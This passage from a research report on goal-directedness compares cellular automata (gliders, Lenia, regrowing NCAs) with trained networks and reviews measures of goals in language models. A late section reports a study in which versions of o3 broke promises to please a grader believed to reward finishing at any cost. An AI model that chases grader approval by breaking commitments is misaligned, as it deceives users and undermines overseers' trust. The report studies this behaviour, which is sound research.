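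McGregor and colleagues describe the result as a kind of no-go theorem, because it shows that agents cannot be recognised just by finding behaviour that is optimal for something, and that a further condition is needed. They suspect that this condition has to do with limits on memory and computation. They also doubt that attributing goals constructed to fit the behaviour would help explain a real system.

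Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. An observer first chooses a "good set" of states of the system and its environment. The system is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset that the system and environment never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can then interpret the system as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as inputs arrive, though these beliefs may be trivial.

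Let the good set be all grids that contain a glider. A glider alone on an endless empty grid always leads to another such state, so these states form a closed subset of the good set, and the glider is a good regulator of its own existence. Its beliefs can be trivial, such as a constant belief that the rest of the grid is empty. This definition distinguishes patterns only by how large the closed subset can be. For a glider, it contains little beyond grids where nothing gets in the way, whereas for a lizard that updates every cell, it includes many damaged lizards.

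MacDermott and colleagues discuss two ways to rule out goals tailored to fit a system's behaviour. The first is to penalise complicated goals, since a goal that spells out the entire behaviour is no more useful for predicting it than a plain record. The second is to let the goal depend on what happens in the world but not on the system's own actions. Otherwise, every deterministic system would get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

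A glider on an empty grid meets both conditions, because "get as far as possible towards the lower right" is a short goal about position, and a glider heading that way pursues it flawlessly. With the four diagonals as its options, it would score ln 4. But the goal no longer fits when the glider's surroundings change. Beer found that many of the disturbances a glider survives turn it round. A reversed glider heads for the upper left just as steadily.

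A definition can therefore exclude the glider by also requiring that one goal keep predicting the system's behaviour when someone disturbs it. MEG lacks this requirement because it measures fit only in the situations the researcher has sampled. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest that intervening on a system's environment may separate its true goals from spurious ones.

### Growth as travel through a space of shapes

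The biologist Michael Levin, whose group built the simulation of aging, takes the broadest view of goals. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026), which Levin co-wrote, defines a goal as a target position in a problem space. This can be a physical space or a more abstract one, such as morphospace, the set of all shapes a body could take. A system is competent to the degree that it can reach the target from diverse starting positions by actively reducing the distance.

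On this view, a salamander that regrows a leg from wherever it was cut is navigating morphospace, and so is a neural cellular automaton that regrows its picture. The review *Theories of Aging* (August 2026) also describes the building of a body as a goal-seeking process.

Hartl and colleagues treat such descriptions as hypotheses about which tools will work on a system, such as rewiring a machine, resetting a thermostat, training a dog or reasoning with a person. These hypotheses can be tested, and the experiments on the lizard give a fairly clear answer. Altering the states of its cells changed its shape only while the interference lasted, but small coordinated changes to the weights of a trained automaton changed the shape permanently. In these terms, the lizard belongs with the thermostat, because a person can reset its target but cannot train it with rewards once its weights are fixed.

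The definition needs the word "actively" because without it, a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl would count as navigating. Hartl and colleagues suggest that groups of cells in animals may sense their present shape, compare it with a target and act on the difference. In a neural cellular automaton, only the training program compares the grid with the target picture. The trained rule moves the grid towards that picture without computing how far away it is. Calling this "error correction" describes the result accurately but doesn't establish that anything in the grid represents the error.

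In the most striking animal example from Hartl and colleagues, planarian flatworms return to an old state by a new method, which no automaton discussed so far has done. Barium, which blocks potassium channels, makes the worms' heads degenerate. The worms then change the activity of particular genes and grow new heads that tolerate barium. Hartl and colleagues stress that flatworms do not encounter barium in the wild, so evolution is unlikely to have prepared this exact response.

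### Returning to a state and finding another way

Hartl and colleagues quote the psychologist William James, who described intelligence as "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly, but if a wall is in the way, he goes round or over it.

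Iron filings, marbles and regrowing lizard patterns all return to an attractor. Returning from many directions involves some variety of means, since a marble rolls left from one side of a bowl and right from the other. But the marble follows the same rule in both cases, rolling downhill, and that rule fails when the route to the target first leads uphill. Romeo has to move away from Juliet for a while to get around a wall and reach her. Tests could look for this ability by blocking the direct route with a wall, moving the target or presenting conflicting cues.

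A study of Particle Lenia illustrates that measuring how a system responds to a disturbance is not enough to show that it is goal-directed. Particle Lenia, which Mordvintsev, Niklasson and Randazzo introduced in 2022, replaces the grid with particles that move freely in space. Each particle moves down the gradient of an energy field that combines repulsion from very close neighbours with a Lenia-style growth function of the local particle density.

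In *Exploring the Adaptive Behaviors of Particle Lenia*, Horibe, Suzuki and colleagues (2023) scattered 200 particles at random and let them settle for 4,000 steps. They then instantly doubled every particle's horizontal coordinate, stretching the pattern to twice its width, and ran the simulation for another 6,000 steps. They repeated this 100 times for each setting of the growth function.

In one setting, the particles had settled into three different forms before the stretch, but afterwards all 100 runs ended in the same rotating form, the "rotor". The stretch moved the patterns into a shared lower-energy form rather than returning them to their earlier ones.

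Across the settings, Horibe and colleagues counted 11 stable forms before the stretch. In some settings the stretched particles turned into a "worm", which moved irregularly and gradually took in the particles around it. They scored each setting by how much the final energy differed between runs and by how much the energy fluctuated within a run. Worms appeared where both scores were high, and Horibe and colleagues interpret this as adaptivity, the ability to adjust to stay viable.

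The two scores seem to indicate the opposite of goal-directedness, because a system that ends up somewhere different after each disturbance is less goal-directed under the working definition. Neither score measures whether the pattern kept anything it needed. Horibe and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators lack a proper definition and that measuring agency directly would require other metrics.

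### Four patterns and the tests they have faced

The next table shows how close researchers have come to the three tests for each main pattern. A Life glider has no target in its grid, so only the first row applies to it.

| Test | Life glider | Lenia pattern among obstacles | Flow-Lenia pattern climbing a gradient | Regrowing neural cellular automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | All 16.8 million surroundings, for one step | Survives most; shape returns, heading does not | Gets past walls; no success rate | Regrows most wounds like those in training |
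| Target in a new place | – | Follows a cue that a person drags; no success rate | Reaches a source at any point on a circle; nobody moved it mid-run | Turns into another emoji when its label changes |
| Wall across the direct route | – | Leaves dead ends, with no target beyond them | Not tried | Nearest attempt: blocking small updates far from a wound |
| Conflicting cues | – | Not tried | Not tried | Nearest attempt: replacing some cells with cells that run another rule |

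Escaping a dead end doesn't by itself show that a Lenia pattern was trying to get somewhere. Hamon and colleagues drew walls, mazes and dead ends by hand and report that their best patterns usually got through, though some well-placed obstacles killed them or made them explode. These patterns keep moving and turn when they lose cells, so they eventually leave most places. The device model of the wall-turning triangle describes this behavior well. The only goal that fits all of it is "stay intact", which a good regulator meets by definition. To show a detour, a pattern would have to reach a cue beyond the dead end more often than it wandered to the same spot without the cue.

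The Flow-Lenia pattern would probably score well on MEG, because the source lay in a different direction in each evaluation and the best patterns still reached it. A short agent model ("go where the chemical is strongest") and a short device model ("matter moves up the affinity map, and the chemical raises affinity") both predict this, which makes the pattern a thermostat in Dennett's sense. If a shapeless cloud of the same matter would also reach the source, reaching it is an easy goal and reveals little about the pattern. Adding a second, weaker source would be more informative, because the two models would start to make different predictions.

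The regrowing lizard does best by Dennett's criterion. "It will restore the lizard" predicts the result of almost any modest wound, and the alternative is to simulate a network of more than 8,000 weights step by step. In Levin's terms, it reaches a fixed position in morphospace from many starting points. The emoji automata have also passed a version of the moved-target test, since they could change from one picture to another when someone changed the label in their cells. But training had covered both wounds and labels, so these results show that the rule learned many routes without showing that it can find one it never learned.

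The last two entries in the lizard's column come closest to testing whether a pattern can reach the same outcome by new means, and the results were poor. Repair got worse when Masumori and colleagues blocked the distant updates, and the lizard sometimes lost its tail when Randazzo and colleagues replaced a tenth of its cells. Training had not included either situation, and an animal might fail equally drastic tests. Even so, there is no recorded case of one of these patterns losing its usual route to an outcome and reaching it by another. Hartl and colleagues mention neural cellular automata that find paths through mazes, but those were trained to do so.

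### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

All these judgments depend on an observer's choices, and Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score such as MEG measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments are about awkward cases. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering at random get the same score. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, no behaviour can count as seeking or avoiding it. Rajcic and Søgaard think more careful definitions could deal with many such cases.

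They consider granularity a more serious problem. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or food now instead of later, and its behavior is consistent with all of these goals. Adding other agents makes the problem harder, because each agent's best action depends on what the others will do, and the calculations soon become intractable.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would reveal its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, so a goal has no unique signature in the weights. This is weak evidence, as they partly concede, since another kind of classifier might have succeeded.

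Cellular automata allow a partial reply to the argument from granularity, because an experimenter can disturb one feature at a time and see which features come back. Some damaged lizard patterns regained their visible form but not their earlier cycle of hidden states, so the visible form is part of the outcome and the exact internal state is not. Crowded gecko patterns regained their shape in a new place, so position is not part of the outcome either. Each test rules out some candidate goals. Infinitely many remain, but the same is true when a biologist swaps a mouse's cheese for something else to learn what the mouse is seeking, and that test is still informative.

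The definition depends partly on an observer, but whether a system meets it can still be a matter of fact. Virgo and colleagues agree with Rajcic and Søgaard that the observer imposes the goal, and say that another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same system. But they add that the patterns in a system's dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real. Once someone has chosen the boundary, the outcome and the disturbances, anyone can check whether the system reaches that outcome by running the simulation again. Goal-directedness is then relative in roughly the way that speed is, since speed depends on a frame of reference but can be measured once one is fixed.

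Rajcic and Søgaard would accept the scores as practical tools if people stated the assumptions behind them. They recommend studying goal-directed behaviour in simulations by observing whether it persists and how it responds to interventions, without first assuming that the system contains a goal. Most of the experiments in the table above already do this.

### Whether Life could do the same

A glider may be the wrong Game of Life pattern to compare with a lizard. Life can run any computation, so a huge Life pattern could simulate a neural cellular automaton with a lizard in it. If someone erased the numbers representing the tail, the simulated lizard would regrow it. Life's simple rule therefore does not rule out regeneration, or even planning, so Life and Lenia must differ in something other than what is possible in principle.

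This is correct, but the machine would withstand only changes to the numbers it simulates. If someone flipped a few of the Life cells in its circuits, it would probably fail, as Flint's adding machine does. An ordinary computer running a lizard has the same weakness, since the lizard can regrow its erased cells but cannot repair the memory chip. How goal-directed a system is therefore depends on which disturbances we consider, and the claim that Life's patterns are fragile is about disturbances to the grid's cells.

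Nothing prevents a Life machine from withstanding those disturbances too, and the hobbyists' work on clearing ash suggests that machines able to cope with some random debris may be within reach. On that reading, Life differs from its continuous successors only in how easily robust patterns can be made and how much they withstand. Even a random search finds some Lenia patterns that survive obstacles, and a few thousand rounds of training are enough to make a neural cellular automaton regrow lost parts.

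Part of this ease comes from being able to choose the rule, which builders in Life cannot do. A fair comparison would fix one Lenia or Flow-Lenia rule in advance, disturb its patterns at random and count how many survive, as Beer did for the glider. The mass-conserving version of Lenia would suit this test because a single rule often supports dozens of moving patterns.

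## What carries over to trained neural networks

The forum commenters who proposed replacing Life hoped to learn about AI systems, which today are trained neural networks. What they could learn depends on which properties the automata share with those networks.

### Grounds for expecting transfer

Like Lenia, a convolutional neural network takes weighted sums over small neighbourhoods and passes them through a fixed function, called the activation function. *Existence of Life in Lenia* equates Lenia's growth function with it. Chan compares Lenia to a recurrent network because both repeatedly feed their output back through the same weights.

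This resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because Life fits Chan's scheme too. Unlike Life, an NCA is trained. Gradient descent sets its weights, as it sets a language model's, and produces hidden channels whose meaning nobody chose. *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata* (Lemke, Ihm and colleagues, 2026) includes training in its definition, counting a system as an NCA only if its training takes at least two consecutive steps into account.

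Networks of both kinds can also fail outside their training conditions. Shapes that an NCA learned to grow by step 96 often fell apart later. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. The NCA loses an ability, whereas the game agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. Alignment researchers worry more about the second kind of failure, and none of the NCA experiments described so far produced it.

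### Grounds for doubt

The original regrowing NCA has about 8,000 parameters, while one of the language models discussed below has 32 billion. An NCA's target is usually a picture that the experimenter supplies. The NCA's cells read only their neighbours, so much of the work on repair concerns how information crosses the grid. Language models mostly avoid that problem because they can draw directly on any earlier word in the text when processing a new one.

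Nobody has shown that a regrowing NCA plans or has a model of its world. That may be due to its training, since a related kind of network does plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a convolutional recurrent network that learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a bad push can be impossible to undo. The network's hidden state contains a plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead.

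*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism. Certain hidden channels each represent a direction, and a high value at a location means that a box there will be pushed that way. The network's kernels extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and obstacles receive negative values. The kernels also encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game. So repeated local operations on a grid can carry out planning if the training task requires it, unlike the task of growing a lizard.

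Researchers can also experiment on large networks directly, but automata have some advantages over them. The experimenter knows the target, the whole system is small enough to inspect, and training hundreds of copies is practical.

### A growth function in a language model

The most literal transfer so far is a text-generation method that Kayama (2026), in *Semantic Lenia*, built around Lenia's growth function. A language model writes by giving every word in its vocabulary a score and drawing the next word according to the scores. Kayama adjusts the scores at each step:

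1. The experimenter picks a few target words, such as "computer", "memory" and "algorithm", and averages the lists of numbers by which the model represents them.
2. The program compares the model's current internal state with this average and rescales the similarity to a value U between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means unrelated.
3. Lenia's growth function turns U into a push between −1 and +1. Below a cutoff the push is zero.
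4. The program multiplies the push by a strength α and by each word's similarity to the target, and adds the result to that word's score.

With μ = 0.49 and σ = 0.03, the push favours the target words when U is between about 0.455 and 0.525. Above that range, the text is too close to the topic and the push turns negative. Ordinary linear steering always pushes towards the topic at full strength.

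Kayama had a 70-billion-parameter model continue the sentence "The secret to a happy life is a lot like". At α = 50, linear steering made the model repeat itself after one step, while Semantic Lenia produced varied text for all 150 steps. Kayama describes such text as a "homeostatic soliton" that orbits its topic.

The comparison favours Semantic Lenia because its push is weaker than the linear one whenever U is away from the peak, and Kayama reports no linear run with the same average push. At α = 50 and the settings above, Semantic Lenia also got stuck repeating a phrase until Kayama changed μ to 0.46 and σ to 0.055. The orbit is also close to where the text would have gone without steering. In a two-dimensional projection of the model's states, the average distance to the topic was 1.394 with Semantic Lenia and 1.403 without steering.

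Kayama tested 779 combinations of μ and σ on a smaller model, using a single random seed throughout. Repeating the sweep on a different graphics card changed the text for 146 of the combinations, so an individual result may be weak evidence about the method.

The experiment carries over a steering formula but no finding about agency. It has no grid or localized pattern, and the average of the target words replaces the kernel. The loop works like a thermostat set by the experimenter, so any goal is in the added formula. Disturbing the text halfway through, for example by inserting a paragraph on another subject, and counting how often it returned to its topic might have produced a finding about agency. Kayama did not report such a test.

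### Automata as training data for language models

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model to predict how NCAs develop, and then trained it on text. They call the first stage pre-pre-training.

Each NCA ran on a 12 by 12 grid of cells with ten possible states. Lee and colleagues drew its network at random and never trained it. They discarded runs that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less, which excludes grids that freeze or repeat. They cut each grid into blocks of 2 by 2 cells and treated each block as a word, so a run became a text of up to 2,048 words. Every run follows a different rule, so a model can predict the next word well only by working out the rule from the earlier words. Lee and colleagues think that language, mathematics and code require the same skill.

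Models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on 164 million words of this automaton data and then on ordinary text. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, usually fell by 4% to 6%, and they reached the same quality up to 1.6 times faster. The automaton data worked better than an extra 1.6 billion words of real text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

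Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of these experiments and got a 5.4% improvement. They then changed the scale of the random values that the model's word representations start from. This alone improved the model without automata by 9.0%, and the automata no longer made a difference. In further experiments with total computation held fixed, using part of it on synthetic data never gave better results than using all of it on text.

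Adding NCA data helped when Stern and colleagues trained on only 50 or 100 million words of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion words. They also found that models quickly lose what they learned from synthetic data once training on text begins. They did not retune the amount of NCA data after changing the starting numbers, so some advantage may remain at other settings.

Synthetic data other than automata may do better. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports gains of 2.7 to 3.6 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, after training on sequences of matching brackets. These gains are not evidence that training on automata helps.

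Even if the gains from training on automata held up, they would be evidence about a training technique, not about agency. Lee and colleagues chose their rules for being hard to compress. They did not select for patterns that last, recover from damage or approach a target, so the changing grids the model learns to predict may contain nothing that anyone would call an agent.

### Automata on reasoning puzzles

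Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then transform a new grid in the same way. In *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI*, Xu and Miikkulainen (2025) trained a separate neural cellular automaton of just over 10,000 parameters for each puzzle. Each automaton starts from the first grid and has ten steps to turn it into the second.

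The NCAs could not solve 138 of the 400 public training puzzles because the grid changes size, or another 90 because the test grid contains a colour missing from the examples. They solved 23 of the remaining 172 (13.4%). Each NCA took only a few minutes to train, and the team wanted to study NCAs, not compete with the best solvers. *ARC-NCA* (2025) describes a similar attempt that includes a version with hidden memory.

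The failures are more relevant to trained networks than the successes. The NCA reproduced the examples almost perfectly on 95 puzzles, but these included only about half of the 23 puzzles it solved. On the remaining 80 or so, it learned a rule that fit the examples but gave the wrong answer on a new grid. The game agent that ran to the right had also learned a rule that fit its training and failed elsewhere.

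Here the experimenter can read both the intended rule and the learned one, which makes such errors unusually easy to study. Xu and Miikkulainen also found in preliminary experiments that varying how many cells skip an update improved results on new grids. They suggest that this filters out weak solutions that merely fit the examples. This finding about generalisation could be tested in other networks, but it doesn't bear directly on goals, because the puzzles never require a grid to recover from a disturbance.

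### Measuring goals in trained systems

People who study goal-directedness in trained systems have mostly worked without automata. In an early attempt, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) score a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. The score is the probability of getting that policy by optimising for a randomly chosen reward, divided by the probability of getting it by choosing actions at random. They estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

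In small artificial worlds of ten states, the most useful clue to whether a policy was optimising for something was whether it stayed in the same state, which optimising policies seldom do. Xu and Rivera then trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on only one word of each answer and others feedback on every word. A classifier could tell from a model's internal activity which kind of feedback it had received. But this shows how a model was trained, which is far from showing that it has a goal. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the ground truth for goal-directedness is hard to establish.

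Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how much of its ability a model uses when given a goal. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

In one task, a model measures blocks with a noisy instrument, then builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. If random choices average 15 cm and the model's measuring skill should allow 17 cm, a 16 cm tower scores 0.5, because it achieves half the possible gain over chance. The team estimated how well a model could do by testing each skill separately and simulating a model that used all of them.

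Most of the models scored below 1, mainly because they measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of the task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The scores are out of date, since all the models are from early 2025 or before, but the method separates unwillingness from inability, which MEG, the score based on predicting choices from a goal, does not do. The method would be awkward to apply to an automaton, because a lizard pattern has no separate skills to test.

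#### The tests that automata have not faced

Researchers have already tested language models with detours and conflicting cues, which nobody has tried with a Lenia pattern. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a 20-billion-parameter model navigate grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares to reach a goal. The model performed equally well when they rotated or mirrored the grid or swapped start and goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it made the necessary detour to fetch the key in every run.

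Keys also distracted the model. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a key, it collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training data that keys matter in games.

They also trained a small network to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid from its activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so many errors may come from an inaccurate map rather than a weak goal. Some of these matches will be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves and two of them can be equally good. No comparable analysis exists for a Flow-Lenia pattern that moves towards a food source, and such a pattern has no known internal map that could be wrong.

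In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for the goal itself inside a programming model with 32 billion parameters, which they gave several small tasks to carry out in order. They found 122 components, called attention heads, whose combined output describes the next task. They could turn this output into a sentence that names the task before the model has begun it. The sentence was correct about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line of code and over 90% a little later. When they copied the output into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same task there.

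The model seems not to carry the goal forward from word to word. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it repeatedly reads the task in its instructions, compares it with the code written so far and works on whatever is missing. They could redirect the model mid-task by changing what the attention heads involved read from the instructions. If their account is right, the model compares the target with the present state, which a regrowing lizard pattern does not do. However, models of this size did not reliably keep to a goal when the team put obstacles in the way.

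#### Changing what a model believes is rewarded

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models pursue the approval of the program that grades them. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, one saying that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and the other that it rewards honesty. If the copies then behave differently, the model's beliefs about the grader affect its behavior. This is a version of the moved-target test that changes what the model believes the target is.

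The team applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. In one task, a model could finish only by breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A growing tendency to do what the grader rewards explains this change better than improved learning from the documents does. In separate coding tests over the same period, sensitivity to the grader rose while sensitivity to the preferences of users and developers changed little.

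No result about cellular automata seems to have predicted or explained any of these findings. The closest is the finding that an NCA repairs the kinds of damage it trained on and often fails to repair others. This fits the language models' trouble with unfamiliar obstacles, but researchers already knew from ordinary networks that training conditions limit what a network can do. Ideas have mostly moved from ordinary neural networks to NCAs. The attempts to mislead NCAs with altered cells, and to reshape them with small weight changes, used methods first developed for ordinary networks.

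### A test of whether calibration transfers

The clearest advantage of an NCA is that the experimenter can choose its target exactly and train many copies. This report proposes the following experiment to show whether that advantage is useful beyond NCAs. Nobody appears to have run it.

The question is whether practice on NCAs helps analysts to identify the objective of a different kind of network. They would disturb one feature at a time, see whether it comes back, and calculate

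score = (r − b) / (1 − b)

where r is the share of runs in which the feature returns and b is the share in which it returns for a network with random weights. If a feature returns in 90% of runs, and in 20% with random weights, the score is 0.875. Subtracting b prevents easy outcomes, such as a marble reaching the bottom of a bowl, from counting as goals. The analysts conclude that a feature belongs to the objective if its score is above some threshold, and the NCAs serve to set that threshold.

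1. A team trains 160 NCAs to grow and repair a lizard beside a landmark cell. Each training objective includes a random selection of three features: colour, orientation and distance from the landmark. To leave out orientation, for example, the program accepts a lizard facing any way. This gives eight combinations with 20 NCAs each.
2. The analysts disturb each feature in each finished lizard, which gives 480 scores. They use half of the NCAs to choose the threshold that best separates features in the objective from the others, and the other half to measure how often it errs.
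3. A second team trains 24 agents with ordinary neural networks to act in a small simulated house. Each agent's reward depends on a secret, random selection of three conditions: standing beside a red box, holding a key, and leaving a door shut. The layout changes in every run, so that a shortcut such as "go right" earns nothing. The team discards and replaces agents that do badly in new layouts, because their learned goal may differ from the reward.
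4. The analysts move the box, take away the key or open the door, apply the threshold from the NCAs without changing it, and name the conditions for each agent.

An analyst who guessed would get all three conditions right for about three of the 24 agents, and would have less than a 1% chance of doing so for eight or more. Getting eight agents right would therefore show that the measure works on these agents, but not that the NCAs contributed anything. To test whether they did, the analysts should repeat the last step with two other thresholds, one set to 0.5 in advance without any data and one tuned on a separate group of house agents whose rewards they know.

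If the threshold from the NCAs does no better than 0.5, calibrating on automata did not help. If it clearly beats 0.5 and comes close to the threshold tuned on house agents, something learned on automata holds for a different kind of network, and the next test would be language models with planted objectives. If only the threshold tuned on house agents works, researchers should calibrate on the kind of system they want to study. Højmark and colleagues did this by first checking their method on language models with known objectives.

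Errors on the NCAs would also be informative. An NCA trained to accept any orientation may still return to the same one, because its Sobel filters give every cell a fixed up and left. Orientation would then get a high score even though training did not require it. Counting such cases among 160 networks would show how often a system restores a property outside its training objective, which is hard to measure in large models.
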